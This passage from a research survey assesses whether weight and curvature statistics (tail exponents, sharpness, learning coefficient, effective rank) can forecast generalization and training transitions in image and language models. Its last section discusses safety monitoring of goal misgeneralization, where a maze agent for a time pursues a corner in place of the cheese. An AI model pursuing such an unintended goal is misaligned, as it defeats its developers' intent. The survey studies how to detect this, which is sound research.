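The best-known study of this kind is *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020). It analyzed hundreds of public models using no training or test data, and compared the results with the accuracies that the models' developers had reported. Its main statistic was a weighted exponent, the average over layers of α times the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue. It compared this with simpler measures, including the log spectral norm, which is the same average without α.

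The table gives R², the share of the variation in test error that a straight line explains, for four families of image classifiers.

| Family | Models | Log spectral norm | Weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These are high values, but the simpler measure did better in two of the four families, and only ResNet-1K has enough models to make the difference convincing. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, the shallowest model was also the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate. Any statistic that changes steadily with depth, including the number of layers itself, would therefore do well.

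The summary of their broader analysis covers 108 of more than 400 models. It includes only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation between the statistic and test error, which guarantees a positive average correlation. Even if a statistic were unrelated to test error, architectures with five models each would average a correlation of about 0.42 after those with negative correlations were excluded.

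Results for language models were mixed. Martin and colleagues compared OpenAI's original GPT, which they describe as poorly trained, with GPT2-small, which has the same number of layers but better training data. The weighted exponent, which should be lower for the better model, was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. Plain α ranked the two correctly. Some layers of GPT had an α as high as 12, while no layer of GPT2-small exceeded 6. But average α changed little as GPT-2 improved with size. It was 3.82 in the medium version, 3.97 in the large and 3.81 in the extra-large.

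In 2022 Yaoqing Yang and colleagues studied language models in much more detail and found that heavy-tail statistics correlated with quality better than more popular measures. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), however, describes predictors that ranked image classifiers by accuracy with an R² above 0.98, even when their only inputs were simple statistics of the weights. The project released 120,000 networks for further tests. A fair test of α would measure how much it adds to predictors like these.

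### Tests that vary one setting at a time

Public models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a statistic predicts their quality. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained their own networks instead. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, learning rate and weight decay, and trained an image classifier for every combination, 2,187 in all. They aimed to stop every network at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss itself would help predict generalization.

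"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" scored more than 40 measures with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A theoretical bound based on each layer's largest singular value scored −0.54, so it ranked about 77 percent of pairs backward. The best sharpness measure scored 0.48, or about 74 percent of pairs correct. It was based on how small a worst-case change in the weights, relative to their size, could push the training error above 10 percent, not on the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

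Jiang and colleagues point out that a measure could reach a τ of 0.36 by ranking networks by depth and ordering those of equal depth at random. They therefore also scored each measure on networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure dropped to 0.11, while the best sharpness measure rose to 0.52.

Rules of thumb based on the settings themselves did even better. Jiang and colleagues tried one for each of seven settings, such as "a higher learning rate generalizes better". Each applied to its own setting, the rules had an average τ of 0.59. For the learning rate, the rule scored 0.73 and sharpness scored 0.76. Sharpness is a single number that can be used without knowing the settings, but an engineer who has the training configuration would learn little more from it about the effect of changing one setting.

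In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about modern networks, mainly transformers, using versions of sharpness that avoid the rescaling objection. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization, but it did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or hurt generalization depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data. The edge of stability may partly explain the link to the learning rate, because the optimizer's settings largely determine sharpness there, however well the network generalizes.

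Averaging over settings can also hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each comparison changed one setting, for example from three layers to four, and used ten trained networks on each side. Every measure had at least one comparison in which it always predicted the wrong direction. One flatness measure did well when depth went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five.

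Dziugaite and colleagues also removed comparisons in which the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from chance. A study that keeps such comparisons partly tests whether a measure can predict noise. For changes in width, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained.

These failures matter for monitoring because an operator has one model with one configuration, and a measure that works on average could still move in the wrong direction throughout that model's training run.

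### The generalization contest

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) made this problem a public contest in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Contestants submitted programs that took a trained image classifier and its training data and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but two with the same architecture could differ by as much as 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

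The organizers released two sets of networks for practice, used two more for a public leaderboard, and kept four hidden sets to decide the winner. The hidden sets included new datasets, which made it harder to win by tuning a measure to the public networks.

The score was based on conditional mutual information. The organizers grouped networks that shared settings such as depth or learning rate, then calculated how much information a program's ranking gave about the true ranking within each group. This limited the credit a program could earn just by detecting depth. But mutual information does not depend on direction, so a consistently backward ranking earned as much as a correct one, even though a backward measure is useful only if it is backward for every kind of network.

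Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma's winning entry measured how well the activations separated different classes and how the network handled blends of training examples, so it required data as well as weights.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined about 150 networks from the two practice sets. They divided the networks into ten groups, each with a fixed depth, and looked at the correlations within each group instead of using the contest's score. In the second practice set's four groups, networks with a lower α tended to have higher test accuracy, as their theory predicts, with τ values of −0.74, −0.67, −0.25 and −0.87. The last value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the listed settings imply that the group contained only six networks.

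Pooling the four groups reversed the trend, so that networks with a higher α were more accurate. The log spectral norm rose with accuracy within each group, contrary to what classical learning theory suggests, but fell with accuracy in the pooled data.

This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In the following made-up example, a measure ranks networks correctly across architectures but incorrectly within each one. Lower values are supposed to indicate better networks.

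| Network | Layers | Measure | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5.0 | 80% |
| B | 6 | 5.5 | 82% |
| C | 6 | 6.0 | 84% |
| D | 12 | 3.0 | 90% |
| E | 12 | 3.5 | 92% |
| F | 12 | 4.0 | 94% |

Among networks of the same depth, the correlation between the measure and accuracy is exactly +1, so lower values always indicate a worse network. Across all six networks, the correlation is −0.76, because the deeper networks have lower values and higher accuracy. An engineer who chose the measure because of this pooled correlation and used it to monitor a 12-layer network could mistake every improvement for a decline.

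Depth does not change during a training run, so the results within groups are more relevant to monitoring than the pooled results. They are also the best evidence for α in the contest data. Across the ten groups, α explained an average of 56 percent of the variation in test accuracy, compared with 24 percent for training accuracy and 37 percent for the log spectral norm.

α loses its advantage over the log spectral norm if only the order of the networks matters. The average τ was −0.50 for α and 0.51 for the norm, so both metrics ranked the networks about equally well once the direction was known. The norm also needs no cut-off. The weighted exponent, which had done well on public models, removed the paradox in the second practice set but explained only 9 percent of the variation within groups in the first.

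Martin and Mahoney proposed average α as a measure of quality after a preliminary look at these same networks, so the result needs confirmation on new ones. The networks within a group also differ in batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay. A correlation between networks with different weight decay does not show that α changes as a single network improves, let alone that it changes before the improvement.

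### Low exponents in the gpt-oss models

Most of these networks are small or old by current standards, and there is much less evidence on α in recent open models. Prakash and Martin discuss two, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They report that both models have unusually many layers with α below 2, a range they associate with overfitting in their theory. They also mention correlation traps, and suggest that these anomalies "may hurt LLM performance in unpredictable ways". They show histograms of α but give no layer counts and don't compare α with any test scores.

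The models' measured performance does not suggest a general failure. At release, OpenAI reported that the larger model came close to its o4-mini on core reasoning tests and that the smaller one performed similarly to o3-mini. Both models did worse than o4-mini on factual recall tests and gave false answers more often. That could be the kind of harm Prakash and Martin have in mind, but OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that smaller models know less about the world.

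Some layers would also have an estimated α below 2 by chance, even in a model that is ideal under the theory. If a layer's true α is exactly 2, the estimate will be below 2 about half the time. If the true α is 2.1 and the tail has 50 eigenvalues, this will happen about a quarter of the time. Counting layers below 2 therefore penalizes models close to the supposed optimum. Values far below 2 would be harder to attribute to chance, so the size of the shortfall matters as well as the number of layers.

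Earlier results also weaken the case for 2 as a threshold. Martin and colleagues cited α values of 1.5 to 5 for nearly all layers in the first networks they studied with this method, and the early layers of the VGG models had values around 2 or below. Half the layers in Prakash and Martin's own addition network had an α below 2 when the network was generalizing best.

The gpt-oss reading looks like a false alarm about overall performance. It might still indicate a narrower fault, but "unpredictable" harm is too vague to test. It would be better to predict a specific weakness in advance, such as a larger drop in accuracy on reworded questions. Researchers could then compare models that have similar benchmark scores but different numbers of layers with α below 2. They could also adjust the low-α layers and see whether the weakness disappears. Even a positive result would not show that α gives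 early warning, because OpenAI published only the finished weights.

Prakash and Martin acknowledge that the link between α and performance depends on context. They note that a model with an α near 2 can generalize poorly, and that very well-trained models can have layers with an α far above 2.

### Privacy leakage from weight spectra

A comparison of finished models can be useful in itself if the property of interest takes a lot of computation to test directly. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, study one such property, a model's vulnerability to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training data. They used a strong version of the attack that involves training 64 additional models for comparison. A weight statistic that identified vulnerable models would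 save much of that work.

The study trained 44 small networks on images and another 44 on numerical tabular data, varying the depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. The table uses rank correlations to show how well several statistics ranked the networks by the attack's overall success.

| Statistic | Images | Numerical table |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 |
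| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Stable rank did better than the generalization gap on both datasets, and unlike the gap it needs no data. But Preen and Smith acknowledge that it may mainly reflect network size. A square random matrix with *N* rows has a stable rank of about *N*/4, so a layer with 512 units starts near 128 and one with 4,096 units starts near 1,024. They don't report how well a simpler predictor, the number of units or weights, would have done.

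Formulas combining the logarithm of stable rank with the generalization gap explained 82 percent of the variation in the attack's success on images and 62 percent on the numerical table, compared with 43 and 38 percent for the gap alone. These formulas were fitted and evaluated on the same networks, so they could be less accurate on new ones.

Stable rank was much less useful when the attacker could misidentify only one in every 1,000 non-members as members. Its correlation with the attack's success was 0.02 on images and −0.44 on the numerical table. For α, the correlations were −0.36 and −0.37, so networks with a lower α leaked somewhat more on both datasets. A model judged better because of its lower α could therefore be less private.

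Preen and Smith also tested whether each statistic could pick out networks on which this attack identified more than 1.5 percent of the training records. The AUROC for α was 0.75 on images and 0.74 on the numerical table. The generalization gap scored 0.79 on the table but only 0.47 on images, slightly worse than guessing. A statistic with an AUROC around 0.75 is too unreliable to certify a model as safe, but it could help an auditor decide which models to attack first. The auditor examines each model once, before release, so the timing of the statistic's changes during training does not matter.

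## Observations of language-model pretraining

Language models begin training with pretraining, a long phase in which they learn to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Published checkpoints from this phase are scarce, but EleutherAI released them for its Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion weights, and the Allen Institute for AI released them for its OLMo models. Researchers can use these checkpoints to compute a statistic throughout pretraining and compare it with what the model could do at each point. Some groups have also trained their own small language models for this purpose.

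### The stages of a small language model

In the most detailed study of the LLC in a language model, Hoogland and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with two attention-only layers and about 3 million weights, on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it leveled off, which divided the run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

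| Stage | Steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learns bigrams |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use the positions of tokens and learns common n-grams |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| 5 | After 17,000 | None |

A bigram is a pair of neighboring tokens. A model that uses only bigram statistics can predict "York" after "New", but its prediction doesn't depend on anything before "New". An n-gram is a sequence of *n* tokens, and in stage 2 the model improved at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. The previous-token heads and induction heads, the same pair as in Howe's experiments, together let a model continue a repeated pattern.

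The first boundary closely matches a change in behavior, since the model's predictions came nearest to pure bigram statistics at around step 900, where the LLC leveled off. The other matches are looser, because the five stages cover the whole run and any change has to fall into one of them. A stricter test would check whether changes in ability cluster around the LLC boundaries more than around randomly placed ones or bends in the loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other random seeds, so the boundaries are reproducible, but that doesn't show they mark new abilities better than another division would.

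The best candidate for an early signal is the fall in the LLC during stage 3. It began about 2,000 steps before stage 4, when the model became able to use earlier text to improve its predictions. But the heads that later formed the induction mechanism had already started passing information to each other in stage 2, so measuring those heads directly would have given an earlier warning. The advantage of the LLC is that it can be measured without knowing which heads to watch.

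A fall in the LLC also has no fixed meaning. In Hoogland and colleagues' linear-regression model, the LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. They suggest that the LLC fell partly because many weights in the normalization layers went to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other weights. An operator who watched only the loss on typical inputs would have missed the damage, and Hessian statistics did not clearly mark most of the training stages either. The LLC did change, which counts in its favor, but it changed during the decline and not clearly before it.

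Hoogland and colleagues found no change in either model that matched the fifth stage. The models may have learned something that the tests didn't cover, or nothing of interest may have happened, and an operator who had raised an alarm at the start of that stage could not have told which.

Barez and colleagues criticize such evidence as retrospective, and their criticism also applies to this method. The smoothing uses later points on the curve as well as earlier ones, and a plateau is hard to recognize until the curve starts to move again. Nobody has yet turned the stages into an alarm rule whose hits and false alarms can be counted.

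In later work, again on a two-layer transformer, George Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for one attention head at a time, or on one kind of text. As Barez and colleagues recount, heads with the same function had LLC curves of similar shape, and the curves helped reveal a previously unknown group of heads that memorize common token sequences. With a curve for each head, an operator could see which part of the network had changed, which is impossible with a single number for the whole network. But these estimates take a lot of computation, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated them only on toy models.

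### Sharpness at seven billion weights

Critical sharpness is practical to compute for much larger models. Kalra and colleagues computed it for public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. The model first trained on 4 trillion tokens of web text. It then went through a phase called mid-training, which used 50 billion tokens from a selected mix that included academic papers, Wikipedia and instructions.

Critical sharpness dropped rapidly early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and all of mid-training. Kalra and colleagues expected the rise because the falling learning rate kept raising the stability limit. The pretraining schedule followed a cosine curve that would have lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak after 5 trillion tokens, but training stopped at 4 trillion. The rate was then about 19 percent of its peak, so the limit was about 5.4 times as high as at the peak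 rate. In mid-training the learning rate fell linearly to zero, so nine tenths of the way through, the limit was ten times as high as at the start of that phase.

A schedule change is most likely to be mistaken for a new ability at the start of mid-training, when developers also switch to data chosen to improve particular abilities. One remedy is to multiply the sharpness by the current learning rate. If the optimizer is holding the sharpness at its limit, this product stays nearly constant, so a change in the product would be more informative than a rise in sharpness alone.

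Kalra and colleagues also used critical sharpness to predict forgetting. They calculated an update to the pretrained model from a mix of mathematics and ordinary pretraining text, then found the smallest learning rate at which that update would raise the loss on another task. Larger steps risk moving the model out of the "pretrained basin", the region of weights where the pretraining loss stays low.

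When the mix was mostly mathematics, the sharpness for pretraining text was about ten times as high as for the other tasks, so even a small step would have damaged what the model already knew. The sharpness curves for the different tasks crossed when pretraining text made up about 70 percent of the mix, which suggested that this mix would allow the largest safe steps.

They then trained the model on 1 billion tokens with various data mixes and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, were usually highest when the model left the basin, while scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, held up best when it stayed inside. The best compromise used about 60 percent pretraining text, close to the 70 percent suggested by the measurements.

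The sharpness measurements used only the starting checkpoint, so they predicted in advance which mix would balance old and new skills, but they did not predict when a new skill would appear. Leaving the basin improved one score and worsened the other, so an operator couldn't tell from an alarm for it whether to intervene. Because the method takes a trial step and checks the loss, it is more an efficient way to use loss measurements than an alternative to them.

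### Effective rank and late deterioration

Some small Pythia models get worse near the end of pretraining, and earlier research attributed this to a low effective rank in the unembedding matrix, the last matrix in the network, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The explanation is plausible because a matrix that uses only a few directions can express only a limited range of predictions.

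Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* that the loss of Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, worsened late in training just as the effective rank dropped sharply. They then trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that it ran its attention and feedforward layers in sequence, while Pythia runs them in parallel. Neither the OLMo model's loss nor its effective rank deteriorated.

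A second version of the OLMo model, trained on less text with a smaller batch size, ended with a much lower rank, but its loss didn't worsen. An alarm triggered by low rank would have been false in this run. The rank fell gradually in this run and abruptly in Pythia-14M, so the speed of the fall might be a better signal than the level. This hypothesis is based on two runs, and in Pythia-14M the rank fell as the loss worsened, not before.

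Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models with 4 million to 75 million non-embedding weights. Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were large exceptions. Among models with 28 million non-embedding weights and a loss near 5, effective rank varied from 40 to 80 percent of its maximum. Larger batches consistently raised rank without reliably improving the model, and weaker weight decay lowered rank without consistently affecting performance. Loss on ordinary text also predicted loss on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as programming languages, better than rank did.

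Rank was more informative about how well a model tolerates compression, which engineers often do by storing a finished model's weights at lower precision. Some of the smallest models performed well despite an extremely low rank but deteriorated badly after compression. The ordinary loss did not reveal this weakness, although compressing a checkpoint and measuring its loss would be a more direct test than measuring rank.

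Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, found a similar late deterioration and showed that the order of the training text can affect it. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens in random order and in three sorted orders, such as from low to high word frequency. They tracked what they call singular entropy, which measures how far the singular values of the unembedding matrix are from being equal. It runs in the opposite direction from the spectral entropy of the weights:

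effective rank = full rank × e^(−singular entropy).

A singular entropy of 0 means that all the matrix's singular values are equal, and a value of 2 means its effective rank is about 14 percent of the maximum.

In models with up to 160 million weights, singular entropy rose sharply late in training when the training data was in random order, and the loss worsened at the same time. Sorted data didn't produce the same spikes. At 410 million weights, the difference between the orders had largely disappeared, so the signal may not matter for the models that companies deploy.

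Elgaar and Amiri also reversed one of the sorted orders. The reversed run lost the original order's late accuracy advantage over random order, but its singular entropy still ended well below the random run's. Low singular entropy therefore did not guarantee better accuracy, even in models with the same architecture and text.

### Phases of activation geometry

Activations swing more widely during pretraining than sharpness does. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of final-layer activations in Pythia and OLMo-2 models.

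Both model families went through the same sequence of phases. While the learning rate was warming up, the rank of the activations collapsed, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text. The rank then grew by a factor of two or three, before falling again as the activations became concentrated along fewer directions. The loss declined almost steadily throughout, so the loss curve alone would not have revealed these phases.

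Li and colleagues connect the phases to abilities in the Pythia models. During the expansion, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of word sequences in the training text, and the match was closest near the end of the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, then rose suddenly, with most of the gain coming during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved through both phases.

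The peak in rank may not give early warning that factual recall is about to improve, because accuracy may already be rising by the time the peak is clear, as with the LLC peak in grokking. The evidence for an early signal would be stronger if recall were measured with a graded score, such as the probability of the correct answer. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, so agreement between the different sizes is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent runs.

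OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and compression late in pretraining. An alarm for the start of compression would have gone off again, and it would have been a false alarm unless another ability emerged with the compression.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a simple linear model. This required only that some classes be much more common than others and that the model have fewer internal dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since a few tokens are very common and the vocabulary is larger than the activations' dimension. The phases may therefore result from learning common tokens before rare ones, in which case they would occur whatever abilities a model was gaining. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

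Another of their experiments raises doubts about what the effective rank measures. When they deleted the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's activations, its SciQ accuracy barely changed, from 83.8 to 84.9 percent. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5 percent, about chance for four-choice questions. The strongest directions influence the effective rank most, but the model could answer these questions without them.

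A similar collapse occurs early in the training of much smaller models. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained one-layer transformers to add neighboring numbers in a sequence. The loss plateaued, then dropped suddenly. Early in the plateau, the activations at different positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. They also report this collapse early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo.

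In the small model, the activations began to separate between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely moving, so they gave an earlier signal than the loss. However, the model also repeated the same token when the activations were parallel, and this repetition declined over the same steps. Counting repeated tokens in the output would have given much the same warning without access to the activations.

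Gopalani and Hu traced the delay to attention. When they multiplied the model's attention to the correct positions by ten from the start of training, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6 and the model learned sooner. Weakening that attention prolonged both the collapse and the plateau. Slow learning of attention therefore probably causes both, which would explain why the activations give a warning. An operator couldn't repeat the experiment for an unknown ability, since it requires knowing which positions the model should attend to.

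### Spectral-edge dynamics

Some researchers study how the weights change during training instead of the weights themselves. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, subtracts each checkpoint from the next, stacks several successive differences into a matrix, and computes its singular values. If the optimizer is moving steadily in two directions while noise pushes it weakly in many others, the matrix has two large singular values followed by much smaller ones. Xu calls the largest ratio between neighboring singular values the spectral edge.

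In a model with 51 million weights that learned to write children's stories, this ratio rose, leveled off and then collapsed at about step 7,500. The pattern was similar across four random seeds. The loss on held-out text leveled off either at the same time as the collapse or one checkpoint (200 steps) later. The collapse would therefore be at best a slightly early signal that the model had nearly stopped improving.

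Whether the edge leads the loss depends on how many weight changes go into the matrix. The table shows the time shift at which the two curves matched best, with the correlation in brackets. The GPT-2 version here has 124 million weights.

| Weight changes in the matrix | Story model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Loss leads by 200 steps (−0.74) | Loss leads by 200 steps (0.87) |
| 15 | Loss leads by 400 steps (−0.09) | – |
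| 20 | Edge leads by 200 steps (−0.55) | No lead (0.80) |
| 25 | Edge leads by 800 steps (−0.15) | – |
| 30 | – | Edge leads by 400 steps (0.88) |

Xu attributes the reversal to the longer stretch of training that a larger matrix covers. But averaging over a longer past normally makes a signal respond later, so an apparent lead that shows up only with long windows is suspicious. If both curves rise and fall repeatedly, a delayed signal can line up with the next swing of the loss and appear to lead it. The longest lead in the story model also has a very weak correlation. A researcher could have presented the edge as either a leading or a lagging signal by choosing which window length to report.

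The choice of ratio causes a similar problem, because someone monitoring a new model would not know in advance which ratio to track. In the story model, Xu tracked the ratio of the second singular value to the third. In GPT-2, that ratio had the weakest correlation with the loss of any that Xu lists, at 0.21. Xu switched to the ratio of the third to the fourth, which had the strongest. By Xu's definition, the edge in GPT-2 came after the first or second singular value, depending on the phase of training.

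Xu changed GPT-2's training text at step 17,800, which also provided a known event for testing the ratio. The ratio changed most steeply 200 steps after the switch. Held-out loss had already fallen from 3.29 to 3.16 at the switch itself, a much larger change than in the preceding several thousand steps, so the event was visible in the ordinary training log before it was visible in the ratio.

A simpler measure of movement, the size of the average weight change, correlated with the loss more strongly than the ratio did in two of the four story-model runs. In GPT-2, Xu found that the ratio helped predict later losses even after removing the part of it that the current loss explained. This is some evidence that the ratio contains information beyond the current loss, but it comes from about 50 checkpoints, and Xu advises caution. Xu concludes that at this scale the edge has no practical advantage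 over measuring the loss directly, and expects it to be useful mainly in cases like grokking.

### Dividing a run into states

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines 14 statistics, including the average size and variance of the weights and the mean and variance of the singular values. At each checkpoint, the 14 numbers form one point in a 14-dimensional space, and a training run is a path through that space.

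A hidden Markov model treats the run as always being in one of a small number of hidden states, each with typical values for the 14 measures and a typical spread around them. A table gives the probability of moving from each state to each of the others between one checkpoint and the next. A fitting program adjusts the typical values and the probabilities to make the observed paths as likely as possible, then assigns a state to every checkpoint. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes complexity.

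Forty networks trained on modular addition that differed only in their random seeds took several routes through the states, and some grokked thousands of passes over the data earlier than others. The fastest route had a moderate drop in the weight norm after the first state, while slower routes had a smaller or larger drop. The norm was the most influential measure here, so it isn't clear how much the other 13 measures added.

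The share of a run spent in each state explained 97.7 percent of the variation in when the network learned modular addition. Hu and colleagues say this is not forecasting. They computed the shares from the whole run, including the part after the network had learned the task. A network that learns late spends more of its run in the states before learning, so a close relationship is almost guaranteed. In an image classifier whose runs all followed the same route, the shares explained only 9.4 percent.

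The model could make forecasts in principle, because its table gives the probability of leaving the current state. But those forecasts would be poor at timing. If the probability of staying is *p* at each checkpoint, the expected stay is

1/(1 − *p*)

checkpoints, which is 100 when *p* is 0.99. The expected time remaining is also 100 checkpoints, whether the run has just entered the state or has already been in it for 200. A standard hidden Markov model therefore can't represent a transition that is getting closer while the run stays in one state.

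Elgaar and Amiri applied the same method to pretraining, fitting one five-state model to runs of the 14-million-weight Pythia under all four text orders. The runs shared one map of states and differed mainly in how long they stayed in each. Earlier work on Pythia by Oskar van der Wal and colleagues had found consistent phases across random seeds. As Elgaar and Amiri summarize it, the representations changed quickly between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, most benchmark gains came between about steps 10,000 and 100,000, and progress then slowed.

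The sequence of states is a useful description of a normal run, and a new run with an unusual sequence would deserve attention. It is less useful for detecting specific changes. Randomly ordered runs of this size deteriorated late in training, yet they passed through the same states as the sorted runs. The states were too broad to distinguish that deterioration, even though one measure, the singular entropy of the unembedding matrix, changed dramatically. Barez and colleagues describe changes of state as flags for candidate events, which researchers must examine by other means.

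### Checkpoints that swing back and forth

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that some changes during pretraining reverse, and then reverse again. Nearly all of the other work discussed here assumes that a language model moves through its stages in one direction.

One test gives the model a list of solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved problem whose answer breaks the pattern. If the previous answer was 3 and the new problem is 68 − 60, a model that continues the sequence answers 4, while a model that does the arithmetic answers 8. OLMo-3 32B scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

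Similar swings occurred in tests of whether the model follows relabeled examples, distinguishes true statements from plausible ones, and avoids tempting wrong answers. The probabilities of the right and wrong answers swung too, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the swings. Meanwhile, the pretraining loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A weight statistic could justify its extra computation here, because the signals that take little compute did not reveal the swings.

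The swings can also affect the final model. Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints the same further training in mathematics. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens, which had done well on their tests, then scored 36.3 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the one from 4.9 trillion tokens, which had done badly, scored 29.8 percent. An operator who knew which way the model had swung could choose a better checkpoint to build on.

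Optimizer instability is an obvious possible cause of the swings. At the edge of stability, the weights might oscillate across a valley in the loss, so that different checkpoints fall on opposite sides. Wen and colleagues tested this by continuing training from a checkpoint for one step, with learning rates as high as 0.01, and the model's answers hardly changed. One step can't rule out an oscillation that builds up over thousands, so they also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which should cancel much of the oscillation. Averaging reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Sharpness may therefore contribute to the swings, but it is unlikely to explain them fully.

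Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow methods compete for limited space in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training decides which one wins. They support this by continuing to train one checkpoint on different selections of text. Selected text kept the model either copying sequences or doing real arithmetic, while on randomly chosen text it kept swinging between the two. If this explanation is right, the recent training data could predict the next swing better than any statistic of the weights.

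No study has yet shown that a statistic tracks the swings in OLMo-3's performance. The large-scale measurements of sharpness and activation rank come from OLMo-2 and Pythia, so they can't be matched to OLMo-3's checkpoints. Their broad trends don't look promising, because critical sharpness mostly rises and activation rank changes direction only a few times, while OLMo-3 lost and regained its ability to do arithmetic within 40 billion tokens. A statistic with such a trend could track the swings only through smaller movements around it.

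A single statistic for the whole network would also track these swings poorly because they don't happen together. On two tests that both ask the model to swap the labels "positive" and "negative" for movie reviews, scores across checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.43. A single statistic can't follow both scores when one rises and the other falls. Statistics for individual layers or heads might do better, but using so many would create many more chances for a false alarm.

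The OLMo-3 checkpoints are public, so researchers could test this directly. They could compute tail exponents, ranks and correlation traps from the weights alone at every checkpoint, fix an alarm rule using the first half of the run, and evaluate it on the second half. One run would contain many reversals and many periods without one, so researchers could estimate a false-alarm rate for a large language model.

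## Misgeneralization and harmful behavior during training

Most of the transitions covered so far were changes in skill, including late generalization collapse, a loss of accuracy that an ordinary test set would reveal. A safety monitor also has to catch a model that stays competent but starts to pursue something its developers did not intend. There is little evidence that weight or curvature statistics can do this, and the most direct experiment uses a very small game.

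### From the corner to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues simplified the cheese maze of Langosco and colleagues to an open 11-by-11 grid. A simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese, and a larger one for taking a shorter route. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random cell in the rest, so heading for the corner often, but not always, led to the reward.

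The network that controlled the mouse typically went through three phases:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way.
3. It took a shortest route to the cheese.

A developer who stopped training in the second phase would have a mouse with the wrong goal. The network keeps this goal permanently if the cheese is in the corner in every episode, as in the original maze, while the corner phases don't occur if the cheese is always in a random cell.

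Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks that differed only in their random seed, and estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase.

| Phase | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| To the corner | 126 | 47 |
| To the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC rose rapidly at each transition, while the regret (the lost reward) dropped. Because the LLC rose during the transitions and not before them, it gave no earlier warning than the reward did. The weight norm was less informative than either, since it rose steadily from about 70 to 77 with no jumps at the transitions.

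The training settings alone gave a better forecast. For the move from the first phase to the second, Elliott and colleagues fitted the formula

steps ≈ −180 + 688 × (share of random-cell episodes) + 15.1/(1 − discount),

where the discount is the factor by which the reward shrinks with each extra move. With a share of 0.6 and a discount of 0.98, it gives about 990 steps. The error was at most about 9 percent, although they measured it on the runs they had used for the fit.

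A low LLC indicates a simple policy, which isn't necessarily a bad one. The LLC was lowest for a mouse that ignored the cheese entirely and intermediate for one with the wrong goal. The direction of change doesn't reliably show whether behavior is improving either. Here, the LLC rose as behavior improved, then drifted down late in the third phase while behavior barely changed. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, it fell while the model got worse on unusual inputs.

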